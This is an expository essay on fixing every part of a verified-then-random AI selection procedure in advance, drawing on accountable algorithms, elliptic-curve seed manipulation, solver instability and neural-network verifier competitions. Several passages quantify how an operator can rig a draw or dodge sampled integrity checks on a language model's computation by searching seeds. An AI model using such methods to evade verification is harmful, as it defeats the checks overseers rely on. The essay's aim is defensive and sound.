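# Committing the whole AI selection procedure before a random draw

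## Choosing among verified candidates by lottery

Some proposals for safe AI use two stages to choose a system to deploy or a plan for it to carry out. A program first checks every candidate (a policy, a plan or a whole model) against a formal definition of safety and drops those it cannot prove safe. A random number then determines which of the remaining candidates is chosen. This prevents anyone from steering the result, but only if nobody can change the rest of the procedure after seeing the number.

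Publishing the list of candidates in advance is too weak a precaution, because the result also depends on the checking program, the statement of safety, each candidate's odds, the order of the candidates and the arithmetic that turns the random number into a choice. Someone who can still change one of these after the draw can often change the winner. The remedy is to fix all of them beforehand, in a way that outsiders can check. No published protocol seems to do this for an entire AI selection, but parts of the case for it come from work on accountable algorithms, public lotteries, cryptographic standards and methods for checking that an AI model produced a given output.

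### Proving candidates safe

The first stage comes from a research agenda that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues set out and named in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance about a system that could do serious damage, since testers may miss the input that triggers the damage. They ask for a quantitative guarantee, which requires three parts. A world model describes mathematically the consequences of each possible output of the AI. A safety specification states, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies evidence that the AI system, or its output, meets the specification in the modeled world. At best the evidence is a formal proof, but it can also be a bound, meaning a proof that the chance of a violation is no higher than some number.

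How feasible this is depends heavily on the setting. Dalrymple and colleagues call writing such specifications routine in automated control, such as for collision avoidance in robotics. A specification for a chatbot that never gives harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world and a definition of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed a programme of this kind with £59 million, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has since narrowed its aims. In the programme thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, as it stood in May 2026, Ammann judges timely international agreement on such gatekeepers for powerful AI less likely than before, and shifts the programme's focus to proof tools and cybersecurity.

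As an easy case, suppose that engineers have eight plans, P1 to P8, for moving a warehouse robot through a building where people also work. The safety specification allows a collision probability of at most 1.0 thousandths. The verifier certifies upper bounds of 0.4, 0.9, 0.7, 1.1 and 0.6 thousandths for P1 to P5, 0.95 for P7 and 1.6 for P8. It runs out of time on P6. P1, P2, P3, P5 and P7 pass and form the eligible list, in a stated order. P4 and P8 are excluded because their bounds exceed the limit. P6 is also excluded, although nobody has shown that it is dangerous.

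Whether a plan passes verification depends on more than the plan. In *Containment Verification*, for example, Moon and Varshney (2026) proved by machine that PocketFlow, a small framework through which language models act on other systems, emits only actions that a written policy permits, whatever the language model outputs. They note that users must still trust the policy, the definitions that tie their abstract model to the running program, the assumption that every external effect goes through the modelled interface, the verifier and its compiler, and a small piece of connecting code. Ammann expects the same on a larger scale, with trust concentrating in specifications and their surrounding assumptions as machines take over the proof search. A selection procedure can most simply treat the world model as part of the safety specification, because changing either can turn a fail into a pass.

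### Why not take the best one

P1 has the lowest certified bound, at 0.4. An equal draw among the five eligible plans would give an average bound of 0.71, so the lottery appears less safe than choosing P1.

The bounds rank the plans less reliably than they seem to, because a plan's true risk can be well below its upper bound. If P2 is hard to analyse, its true risk could be 0.1 despite a bound of 0.9, while P1's is 0.4. The world model may also be wrong. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model errs with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model should meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand-step plan with an error rate of one in a million per step, model error alone could add up to about 1.0 thousandths of risk, nearly twice the gap between the best and worst eligible plans.

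Noise of that kind makes the ranking less useful, but it doesn't by itself make P1 a bad choice. P1 could be a bad choice because of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Dalrymple and colleagues apply this to safety specifications. A proxy for harm can track real harm in normal situations but stop tracking it when a capable system optimises for the proxy. Partly for this reason, they want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which removes the pressure to optimise further. Choosing the plan with the lowest bound among those that pass restores that pressure. The chosen plan may be the most careful one, or the one about which the world model is most mistaken.

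How much this matters depends on how the candidates came about. Taking P1 is probably fine if engineers drew up the eight plans by hand. If an AI system searched through millions of plans for low bounds, the top scorer is suspect, but so are the others, and a lottery among them doesn't help if they all exploit the same flaw in the verifier.

Related designs use randomness for similar reasons. One is the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from its top few per cent of actions, introduced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's note *New paper* (2015). Maximising typically leaves one policy, or a few equivalent ones, to choose from, whereas meeting a target or staying within a limit leaves many. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, from the SatisfIA project on agents that meet targets instead of maximising, treats this wider choice as freedom that a designer can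 use for safety. The designer can use it by choosing at random or by applying further safety criteria.

A fair lottery also leaves people little to gain by manipulating the selection, an argument separate from optimisation. Plans that are equally acceptable on safety will differ in other ways, and people will have favourites. Under a known scoring rule, whoever writes the plans can tune one to come first, and whoever runs the selection can influence the scoring. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an earlier plan by davidad, the guaranteed-safe paper's lead author, includes something similar to a lottery. An algorithm weighs what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects a compromise, "with randomization from a verifiable source like drand", a public source of random numbers. The plan, which davidad has since marked as largely outdated, mentions the draw only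 in that parenthesis and follows it with a review in which the stakeholders decide whether to deploy the result.

### The draw as one function

A program that chooses at random usually takes its random numbers from the computer it runs on, so nobody can repeat the run afterwards. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) recommend a different design in *Accountable Algorithms*, published in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review* in 2017. The program receives one short random value, the seed, and computes everything else from it by fixed rules. Anyone who has the seed, the program and its other inputs can replay the decision and get the same answer.

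The seed must come from a source that no interested party controls. This could be dice or lottery balls at a public ceremony, or a public randomness beacon, which is a service that publishes fresh random values at regular times. When Kroll and colleagues wrote, the best-known beacon belonged to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They report some distrust of it because the National Security Agency had very likely put a back door into an earlier random-number standard from the same institute. They advise mixing several sources, so that a cheat would have to control them all.

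In the warehouse, the seed is a number s from 000 to 999, and the draw is the moment when s becomes known. Suppose the operator has given the five eligible plans a weighting distribution of 10, 30, 20, 25 and 15, for a total of 100. The plans fill a hundred slots, numbered 0 to 99, in order, with P1 taking the first ten, P2 the next thirty, and so on. The winning slot is the whole part of s × total / 1000.

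| Plan | Certified bound (thousandths) | Result | Weight | Slots | Winning seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.4 | pass | 10 | 0–9 | 000–099 |
| P2 | 0.9 | pass | 30 | 10–39 | 100–399 |
| P3 | 0.7 | pass | 20 | 40–59 | 400–599 |
| P4 | 1.1 | over the limit | – | – | – |
| P5 | 0.6 | pass | 25 | 60–84 | 600–849 |
| P6 | none | timeout | – | – | – |
| P7 | 0.95 | pass | 15 | 85–99 | 850–999 |
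| P8 | 1.6 | over the limit | – | – | – |

If the seed is 595, then s × total / 1000 is 59.5. The whole part is 59, and slot 59 belongs to P3. This is P3's last slot, and slot 60 belongs to P5.

Written out as a function, the whole procedure looks like this:

```
eligible list = order( candidates that pass( verifier, specification ),
                       tie-breaking rule )

choice        = mapping( seed, eligible list, weights )
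```

The tie-breaking rule orders candidates that the other rules leave tied. The seed-to-choice mapping is the exact computation in the last line, which here means multiplying, dividing and dropping the fraction. The function has seven inputs, including the candidates and the seed, and all but the seed should be fixed before the draw.

Educated Guesswork's *Verifiably selecting taxpayers for random audit*, a blog post on how a tax office could prove that it picks people at random, lists three things to publish before anyone knows the seed: the names in a fixed order, the algorithm that generates numbers from the seed, and the method for obtaining the seed. These cover the basic case, where the names already exist. In the AI case, a computation produces the list used in the draw. Publishing P1 to P8 fixes the inputs to that computation, but it doesn't fix that P1, P2, P3, P5 and P7 come out,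 or their order and weights.

So an operator who has published all eight plans but nothing else may still be free to decide, after the number 595 has been drawn, how long the verifier runs, where the limit lies, or how to treat a fraction.

### Procedural regularity

A rigged draw can look the same as an honest one. Kroll and colleagues observe that if a decision depends on a random value, every outcome that some possible value would have produced has to count as valid, however unlikely it is. For example, if a coin lands heads 99 times in 100 and an official reports tails, nobody can show that the report is false. In the warehouse, each of the five eligible plans has some chance of winning, so no announced winner would look suspicious. An operator who wanted P1 and could run the draw in private could repeat it until P1 won, which would take ten attempts on average. Kroll and colleagues note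 that a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes in minutes. A subtler method is to look at the random values first and then rearrange the decisions so that each case gets a value that produces the result the operator wants.

Statistics also gives outsiders little help in judging whether a draw was fair. Educated Guesswork discusses a dispute over the US tax service's selection of James Comey and Andrew McCabe, both targets of President Trump's hostility, for a kind of audit that selects roughly one taxpayer in 20,000 to 30,000. The coincidence is weaker evidence of targeting than it looks, because Trump disliked many people and some of them were always fairly likely to be selected. Outsiders could not see the process, so they could not determine whether it was fair. They would have even less evidence about an AI selection, since there may be only one draw.

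Publishing the program isn't enough either, because outsiders who can read every line of a lottery's code still cannot tell whether the operator ran it once or fifty times. *Accountable Algorithms*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that predates the article of the same title, distinguishes two things people want, transparency and accountability. Transparency means that the public knows the rule, while accountability means that the public can check that the authorities followed it in a particular case, such as when an airport says it picked a traveller for a search as one of a random 5 per cent. The public can check such a pick afterwards even if nobody could have predicted it.

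Kroll and colleagues call the property they are after procedural regularity, and theirs is the clearest earlier statement of what a fair AI lottery needs. It has four parts:

- The same policy produces every decision.
- The decision-maker specifies the policy fully, and records it reliably, before knowing the particular people it will affect.
- Anyone with the policy and the inputs can reproduce the decision.
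- Random inputs, where there are any, lie beyond the control of every interested party.

A good seed handles the last part and helps with the third. Showing that a full policy existed on a certain date, possibly without revealing it, requires a cryptographic tool called a hash function, which turns a digital file of any size into a short value of fixed length. Changing a single character gives a completely different value, and with a sound hash function nobody can feasibly find two files that share one. Publishing a file's hash therefore commits the publisher to that exact file, but it may not keep the file secret. If the file has few possible contents, an outsider can hash every possibility and compare the results with the published hash. Educated Guesswork makes this point about social security numbers, of which there are only a billion. A collision limit would be even easier to guess,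 since there are perhaps only a few dozen plausible ones.

A commitment closes that gap. In the simplest form, the publisher joins a long random secret to the file and publishes a hash of the two, then reveals both so that others can recompute the hash. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope. A commitment is binding, meaning the publisher cannot later produce a different file that matches the hash, and hiding, meaning the hash reveals nothing about the contents. If the contents must stay secret permanently, a zero-knowledge proof can show that they have some property without revealing them.

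The article's test case is the lottery through which the US State Department hands out 50,000 immigrant visas a year. The software took its random numbers from the operating system, so nobody could replay a draw, and the lottery for fiscal year 2012 at first gave incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Kroll and colleagues propose that the department publish a commitment to its source code long before it decides anything, commit to the applications as well, and use a seed that it cannot control alone. They admit that it is hard to stop the department from adding invented applicants to the pool and giving their visas to whomever it likes. An AI developer could do much the same by submitting several near-copies of a favourite plan, each safe and each with its own share of the weight.

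That gap concerns timing as well as honesty. Procedural regularity, as the article defines it, means that rules are consistent and set before the cases, though not necessarily that they are good. For AI selection, this means setting the rules before the candidates are known. Suppose the warehouse operator chooses the collision limit after seeing that P7 has a bound of 0.95. A limit of 1.0 gives P7 its fifteen slots, and a limit of 0.92 gives it none. In either case, the operator can still commit to the whole procedure before the seed is drawn and run the lottery correctly. Committing before the draw prevents people from fitting the rules to the seed, but they can still fit the rules to the candidates unless the safety specification is on record before the candidates come in.

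## How much influence an unfixed element gives once the seed is known

Fixing the safety specification early does not stop an operator from exploiting the seed if other parts of the procedure stay open. Once the seed is known, the operator can work out who wins under each variant, meaning each complete version of the procedure that outsiders would accept. The operator can then choose a variant that gives the result they want and present it as the real procedure. The operator's influence depends on how many variants there are and how much their effects differ.

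### Counting the variants

Suppose there are M variants, and each one alone would give the wanted outcome with probability p. Each variant then has a set of winning seeds that makes up a share p of all possible seeds. The operator succeeds if the actual seed is in at least one of these sets. Together, the M sets cover at most a share Mp of the seeds, so the chance of success is at most Mp, however the variants are related.

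If the variants are independent, the operator succeeds with probability exactly 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ, because each variant misses with probability 1 − p and all M miss with probability (1 − p)ᴹ.

An operator who has published only the list of candidates can still set five things: the verifier, the safety specification, the weights, the tie-breaking rule and the seed-to-choice mapping. If each has just two settings that the operator could defend in public, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 variants. For a favourite plan with a fair chance of 5 per cent, the figures are:

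| Elements left open | Variants (M) | Upper limit (Mp) | Chance if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 2 | 10% | 9.8% |
| 2 | 4 | 20% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 40% | 33.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 56.0% |
| 5 | 32 | 100% | 80.6% |

With all five elements open, a one-in-twenty chance rises to about 81 per cent. (In the last row, Mp is 1.6, which is uninformative as an upper limit because a probability can't exceed 1.) Two settings per element is a modest assumption. With three, there are 243 variants, and the operator would fail about four times in a million.

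Avoiding an outcome is easier still. In the warehouse, P2 wins on 30 per cent of seeds. An operator who only wants to avoid P2 fails only if every variant picks it, which happens 9 per cent of the time with two independent variants and 0.24 per cent of the time with five.

### Variants that overlap

Real variants are rarely independent, because they share most of their parts and all use the same seed. In the warehouse lottery, P5 wins on seeds 600 to 849, a quarter of the total, if the operator drops the fraction when computing the winning slot. If the operator rounds to the nearest whole number instead, P5 wins on seeds 595 to 844. An operator who can choose either method after seeing the seed can make P5 win on any seed from 595 to 849, which raises its chance from 25 per cent to 25.5 per cent. Two independent variants would have raised it to about 44 per cent.

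Suppose instead that the operator may list the eligible plans forwards or backwards. In the backward order, P7 takes the first fifteen slots and P5 the next twenty-five, so P5 wins on seeds 150 to 399, none of which are among its original winning seeds. Being able to choose between the two orders doubles P5's chance to 50 per cent, which is exactly the Mp limit and more than independent variants would give.

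The 81 per cent figure could be too high or too low. Most small changes to a procedure probably behave like the rounding rule and leave the winner unchanged for nearly every seed, in which case counting variants overstates the danger. But an operator who means to cheat can choose which elements to leave open, and would choose the ones that change the winner most often. Outsiders who cannot work out the overlaps can still rely on Mp if they can count the variants.

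### A million ways to choose a curve

Counting them is hard, because it means guessing what people would have accepted. The best attempt comes from cryptography. Much internet traffic relies on elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 3x + b over a huge, finite set of numbers. Usually a standards body picks the curve and everyone else uses it. Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that nearly every value of b seems to be secure, but that someone could in principle engineer a value that weakens the encryption.

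Standard-setters therefore try to show that they could not have rigged the curve. One method is to compute it by a fixed recipe from a familiar constant such as π or e, called a "nothing-up-my-sleeve number". The German-led Brainpool consortium did this, although most of its published curves don't follow from its published recipe. The constant serves as the seed, and because everybody already knows it, writing the recipe is like writing a lottery's rules after the draw.

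In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015), Bernstein, Chou and colleagues studied how much freedom this leaves. The paper is a mock manual for a saboteur who secretly knows how to break a small fraction of curves and wants one of them to become a standard. As a harmless stand-in for the secret weakness, they chose in advance to look for the string BADA55 among the 128 hexadecimal digits of a curve coefficient. It should appear by chance in about one in 136,000 curves.

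They identified millions of natural-sounding recipes and ran about 2²⁰ of them, roughly a million, in a few hours on a computer cluster. Mp is also the expected number of successes, here about eight, and the string appeared in quite a few of the results. They published two recipes that produce it, one starting from cos(1) and the other from e. Having two gives some assurance that they hadn't just run a few recipes, noticed a funny word and claimed afterwards to have been looking for it.

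The million recipes came from a short list of dull technical decisions. With the options rounded, it multiplies out like this:

| Decision | Options tried | Recipes so far |
|---|---|---|
| Which constant, or its reciprocal | about 34 | 34 |
| Where to start reading its binary digits | about 2 | 68 |
| Whether to cut off or round the last digit | about 1.5 | 102 |
| Which hash function | 10 | 1,020 |
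| Size and position of a counter | 9 | 9,180 |
| Length of the hash input | 6 | 55,080 |
| Byte order | 2 | 110,160 |
| How to derive one coefficient's input from the other's | 8 | 881,280 |

No single row looks like much of a loophole. Fixing the constant, the row with the most options, would still leave about 26,000 recipes. Bernstein and colleagues note that the exact number of options in any one dimension matters little, because the options multiply across dimensions. They estimate that also varying the prime number behind the curve and a few other features would have given them more than 2³⁰ recipes, or about a billion.

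They also report that people who see a single recipe typically notice only a few of the choices behind it and find it inconceivable that there could be a million alternatives. This is the researchers' own experience, not a controlled study, and they also judged for themselves what counted as "natural-sounding". Still, they drew most of their options from published standards and gave a justification for each. For example, a saboteur could defend the old hash function SHA-1 as the existing standard's choice, or SHA-512 as the maximum-security option. An AI developer could just as easily call a short time limit for the verifier economical or a long one thorough.

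Simpler selection rules can still leave many choices open. Some cryptographers have proposed dropping the constants and hashes and taking the smallest coefficient that passes the security tests. Bernstein and colleagues count 294,912 defensible ways to do this by multiplying the options for the size and shape of the prime, the form of the equation, the exact tests and the meaning of "smallest". They left out some options that would often have led to the same curve. Requiring the fastest secure curve leaves fewer than 960 possibilities by their estimate, since outsiders can run speed tests themselves. Bernstein designed the best-known curve of that kind, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone can check the multiplication. The team knew of no proposal that leaves only one curve, and they don't claim that anybody has sabotaged a standard.

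In an AI lottery, a good reason for a setting is weak evidence that the operator didn't choose it for its result, because good reasons are easy to find for the alternatives too.

### Checking a hash does not check the seed

Other standards start from an arbitrary-looking number, also called a seed. The standard-setter publishes the seed with the curve, so anyone can hash the seed and confirm that the curve's coefficient follows from it. Several standards describe such curves as "verifiably random".

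The BADA55 Research Team, as Bernstein's group calls itself, objects that this check verifies only a hash computation, so a curve would pass even if nobody had used any randomness in choosing its seed. To show this, the team spent about two days on 41 graphics processors generating about 2⁵⁰ (roughly a million billion) curves of this kind, and published three. Each meets the usual security criteria and has a coefficient that begins with BADA55EC, which should happen about once in 4.3 billion curves.

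The method was to try seeds until one worked. A sound hash function stops anyone from working backwards from a wanted coefficient to a seed, but a saboteur can still try trillions of seeds and keep the best. The saboteur then publishes that seed and claims it was the first one tried.

A recipe has to sound reasonable, which puts some limit on M, but seeds are supposed to look arbitrary. Nobody has to justify the choice of seed, so M is limited by the available computing power instead.

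### Where the NIST seeds came from

For 26 years, people worried about this with some of the most widely used curves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published them in 2000 with seeds that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation. The best account of the seeds' origin came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who remembered hashing a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas could not recall the exact words, and nobody ever found a sentence that produced the seeds.

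Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) settled the matter that October: "It's just timestamps". According to Faridi's *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (2026), an internal research version of Claude found the answer in under 30 minutes without being told about the joke-sentence theory. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer in 2023, wrote a separate program to check it and paid the bounty.

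*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes an ordinary method for choosing the seeds. Someone gave the current time in seconds to drand48, a standard random-number generator, took its output twenty bytes at a time, and tested each string as a seed until one produced a valid curve. The seed of the popular curve P-256 is the 1,842nd string from a run started on 16 August 1997 at 01:52:34 UTC.

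The method yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and P-256 comes from the second valid seed of its run, not the first. Valsorda looked for a rule that would explain the missing seeds, such as a bug in the 1997 software, but found none that fit well.

Even so, we can now count the variants. Valsorda supposes that the NSA could pick any second in 1997 and 1998 and then any of the first sixteen suitable seeds from that start. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, which makes about a billion variants, or "barely 30 bits of freedom". In 2017, Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a method of sabotage that needed 70 bits, about a trillion times as many variants, so the discovery rules that method out.

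The Mp limit favours the operator when the weakness is rare. If a secret weakness affected one curve in 2⁵⁰, a billion variants would have given the NSA at most about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it, however the variants were correlated. The limit doesn't rule out a more common weakness in the same way. A billion variants would be plenty to find a flaw that affects one curve in a million, and Bernstein's group managed something comparable with a thousandth as many. Cook concludes that the discovery clears the curves altogether. For common flaws, that conclusion depends on an older argument by Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, which Valsorda finds convincing, that decades of public research would very likely have found such a flaw.

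The NSA could have avoided most of the suspicion by publishing its method at the time. Even a dated commitment to the method and the starting time would have left some doubt, because the agency could first have run drand48 privately for millions of starting times and then committed to the one that suited it.

### Searching before the draw

That last possibility, a search before the draw, differs from post-draw choice, where the operator varies the procedure after the seed is settled. In a search before the draw, the operator can compute the seed in advance, tries many versions of the procedure in private, and commits only to one that gives the result they want. The commitment is still genuine, because it predates the official draw, the operator follows it exactly, and anyone who replays the computation gets the announced result.

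An AI developer could create this problem by accident by writing every element of the procedure into a single document, the manifest, and taking the seed from the manifest's hash. This method needs no ceremony or outside source of randomness, but adding a blank space to the manifest changes the hash and therefore the seed. An operator who favours a plan with a 5 per cent chance of being selected needs twenty attempts on average, and ninety attempts give a 99 per cent chance of success. Overlap doesn't help the public this time, because each new hash is unrelated to the last, so the attempts are practically independent. The operator also doesn't need to defend any setting, since every version of the manifest has the same content.

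Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, measured a search of this kind in a related problem. A company runs a language model for a customer, who wants evidence that the company did the promised computation. Proving every step is slow, so the company splits the computation into chunks, commits to the values that pass between them, and proves only a random sample of chunks. If a hash of the commitments determines the sample, a cheating company can falsify one of the values, check which chunks would be sampled, and keep altering the false value slightly until the sample misses the bad chunks.

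Their test used GPT-2, a small early language model, with 25 chunks open to sampling. One false value spoils two chunks, one on each side of it. A random sample of ten misses both with probability (15 × 14) / (25 × 24), or 35 per cent, so the check should catch the cheat 65 per cent of the time. A cheat who is free to search needs about 2.86 attempts on average (1 divided by 0.35). Lim and Yong ran 200 trials per setting, and their measured averages matched this formula. Each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds on a laptop, because it doesn't involve running the model again, so defeating the check takes about 36 milliseconds on average.

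Making the check stricter barely helps. By the same formula, sampling twenty chunks instead of ten would catch a single attempt at cheating 97 per cent of the time, but a cheat who keeps trying would need only about thirty attempts, which would take less than half a second.

A random value from outside does help if it arrives after the commitments are in. Lim and Yong call for a trusted service to record exactly one set of commitments for each request, because a cheat who can register several sets and choose among them later can still search for a favourable one. The auditor then supplies a fresh random number, or both sides use a value from a public beacon at a time they named in advance. The cheat now gets only one attempt and escapes 35 per cent of the time, as the check's designers intended. Lim and Yong's software accepts such an outside value, but whoever deploys it has to build the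 recording service.

An AI lottery needs the same order, with the manifest recorded before an outside source produces the seed. This prevents anyone from searching for a favorable result before the draw, but it prevents choices after the draw only to the extent that the manifest is complete.

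## The verifier: version, settings and time limit

The manifest needs more than the verifier's name, because the same program can pass a plan on one run and not on the next. In the warehouse, the verifier ran out of time on P6 after 600 seconds. Suppose it would have finished within 900 seconds and certified a bound of 0.8 thousandths, under the limit of 1.0. P6 has a weight of 20 and comes between P5 and P7.

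If the operator raises the time limit to 900 seconds after the draw, P6 joins the eligible list and the weights add up to 120. The seed 595 then gives 595 × 120 / 1000 = 71.4, so the winning slot is 71, which belongs to P5. The choice moves from P3 to P5, even though only P6's verdict changed.

| Plan | Slots at 600 s | Winning seeds at 600 s | Slots at 900 s | Winning seeds at 900 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
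| P1 | 0–9 | 000–099 | 0–9 | 000–083 |
| P2 | 10–39 | 100–399 | 10–39 | 084–333 |
| P3 | 40–59 | 400–599 | 40–59 | 334–499 |
| P5 | 60–84 | 600–849 | 60–84 | 500–708 |
| P6 | – | – | 85–104 | 709–874 |
| P7 | 85–99 | 850–999 | 105–119 | 875–999 |

P6 pushes P7 back by twenty slots, and would do the same to every later plan on a longer list. The total also grows, so the winning seeds of the earlier plans move too. The winner changes on 348 of the 1,000 seeds, and on 182 of those the new winner is a plan other than P6. An operator who can pick the time limit after seeing the seed can make P5 win on any seed from 500 to 849, which raises its chance from 25 to 35 per cent. Picking the rounding rule raised P5's chance by only half a percentage point.

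### What a run depends on

Many verifiers check safety by searching for a counterexample, a situation in which the candidate would break the specification. They hand the search to a solver, often an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, a general-purpose program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. The candidate passes if the solver shows that no counterexample exists and fails if the solver finds one. The solver may also return "unknown" or run out of time. No known method is fast on every such problem, so solvers use rules of thumb to choose what to try next, and a trivial difference at the start can make the search far longer.

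| Part of the run | How it can change a verdict |
|---|---|
| Verifier version | A new release fixes a bug or searches in a different order |
| Solver and libraries | Each has its own versions and its own bugs |
| Numerical precision | Rounding moves a bound across the limit |
| Hardware | A faster machine finishes in time; another chip rounds differently |
| Solver seed (separate from the seed of the draw) | It changes the order of the search, and so the running time |
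| Time and memory limits | The search stops just before or just after it would have succeeded |
| Rule for "unknown" and "timeout" | The operator excludes the candidate, tries again or asks another verifier |

People often set time limits for reasons unrelated to safety. VNN-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks, uses a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the organisers allow 116 seconds per check so that all 186 checks fit into six hours. An operator could defend 100 or 200 seconds just as well.

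How much a solver can do within a limit in seconds also depends on the speed of the machine. Some solvers can limit the number of steps instead, which removes most of that dependence.

### Same question, different verdict

Researchers call a solver unstable when changes that preserve a query's meaning still affect whether, or how fast, the solver answers it. Mariposa, a tool and benchmark from 2023, measures this by rewriting a query without changing its meaning and counting how often the solver still succeeds.

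Evans, Hansen and Shorter (2026), in *Quantifying SMT Solver Instability for Formal Verification*, extended the method to 60,000 rewritten queries from two kinds of program-checking tool and the 2025 SMT solver competition. Only the order in which each query listed its conditions varied. They ran two widely used solvers, Z3 and cvc5, for up to twenty minutes per query. They counted a query as unstable if the solver's success rate was clearly between 5 and 95 per cent, or if it always succeeded but in very different times.

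Between 0 and 9 per cent of randomly chosen queries were unstable, depending on the solver and the source. Among queries chosen for being hard, the share reached 29 per cent in the worst group. Some queries took nearly sixteen minutes in their original order but finished almost at once when reordered. With a 900-second limit, the order of the conditions alone would determine the verdict in these cases.

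These queries concern ordinary software, and nobody seems to have run the same test on AI plans or policies. The solvers are the same, though, since Dafny, the language in which Moon and Varshney proved their result about PocketFlow, relies on an SMT solver. Evans and colleagues also found that harder queries tend to be less stable. A candidate like P6, which the verifier nearly finishes checking, is a hard query almost by definition, so the low average for random queries probably understates the instability of such candidates.

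*A Deeper Look at Depth* (Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates one cause of instability with a function f that grows at every step, so that f(x + 1) > f(x) for every x, and the conditions f(0) > 0 and f(3) < 0. These contradict each other, which a solver can show by applying the growth rule at 0, 1 and 2. Such rules can generate new terms for ever, so the solver counts how many steps deep each term is and stops at a set depth, here 3.

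Now suppose another rule also produces f(2) but counts as three steps. If the solver reaches f(2) through this rule, it records a depth of 3, cannot take the last step, and returns "unknown". If it reaches f(2) through the original rule, the depth is 2 and the proof succeeds. The order of the search determines which happens.

Version 5.0 of Z3 counts depth in a way that avoids this. On the least stable part of the Mariposa benchmark, the change cut flips between "proved" and "unknown" by 94 per cent. But it also means that a manifest naming Z3 without a version leaves a choice between two different verifiers. According to *Sundance* (2026), other fixes, such as rewriting queries into a standard form or removing irrelevant conditions, help but do not solve the problem. The paper presents a solver small enough for the makers of a verifier to keep their own copy and decide when it changes.

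### Wrong verdicts and rounding

An unstable verifier may fail to prove a safe candidate safe, but an unsound one is worse because it can pass an unsafe candidate. VNN-COMP offers some of the best evidence on how often this happens, because the organisers run all the tools on the same problems and hardware of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and a timeout, a crash or an "unknown" earns nothing.

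In 2026, five of the thirteen tools had no wrong results on the main set of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and had one wrong result. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, solved 2,637 and had 94 wrong results, and an unfinished newcomer had 955. These counts include cases where a tool reported a violation without a valid counterexample, an error that would exclude a safe candidate but not admit a dangerous one. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so a false "safe" is discovered only if another tool finds the counterexample, and some errors have probably gone unnoticed. This is why some of the test problems have planted counterexamples or known answers.

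The choice of verifier matters even among good tools. α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties, NeuralSAT 1,639 and the fifth-placed NNV 1,028, partly because NeuralSAT and NNV skipped some of the problem sets. Ladner and colleagues report that even α,β-CROWN, the best tool, timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks about image classifiers with a limit of 1,000 seconds per task. It timed out on 5 per cent of tasks overall, but 14 per cent for one of the six networks.

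Computers round most numbers, so chips that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different sums. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers found counterexamples that broke the specification on one machine but not on another, so they scored everything twice. They counted 62 wrong results with no tolerance for rounding and 495 with a tolerance of one millionth, because the tolerance led them to accept more counterexamples, which contradicted more "safe" verdicts. One tool accounted for most of the increase, but the tools in fifth and sixth place also changed.

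In response, the 2026 organisers now replay every counterexample in one fixed environment, specified down to the version numbers of Python and of the program that runs the networks. A lottery operator should do much the same. The organisers don't penalise the finder of a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance, but they don't count it against a rival's proof either. They concede that the fixed environment makes borderline verdicts repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

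The larger gap is between the network that a verifier analyses and the one that people use. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) concludes that a verifier can correctly cover every output a network would produce with perfect arithmetic and still miss outputs of the deployed network, which rounds. According to the paper, every verifier known to its authors has this problem. They offer no working solution, but they expect one to need exact knowledge of the precision and rounding rules of the machine in use. An operator who wants the verdict to apply to the deployed system therefore has to fix the candidate's running environment as well as the verifier's.

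Rounding can change a verdict only for candidates very close to the limit. In the warehouse, P7 at 0.95 and P4 at 1.1 are both too far from the limit for rounding to matter. The time limit is likely to matter more often.

### Certificates and small checkers

These settings matter less if eligibility doesn't depend on the run. A verifier that proves a plan safe can record the proof in a proof certificate, a file that a much simpler program, the checker, goes through step by step. The operator commits to the checker and the certificates before the draw, and a plan is eligible if its certificate passes. Then it doesn't matter which solver found the proof, on what hardware or after how many hours. If a longer run finds a certificate for P6 after the draw, it is too late to make P6 eligible.

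A counterexample doesn't need a certificate, because anyone can check it by running it through the network. To prove that there are no counterexamples, a network verifier usually splits the problem into cases and rules out each one. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the resulting certificate as a tree of those splits, with a short proof at the end of each branch.

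The short proof can be just a list of numbers. Suppose that in one case a collision would require x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2 and x + y ≤ 3 all at once. Written as upper limits, these are:

```
-x      ≤ -2
    -y  ≤ -2
 x + y  ≤  3
```

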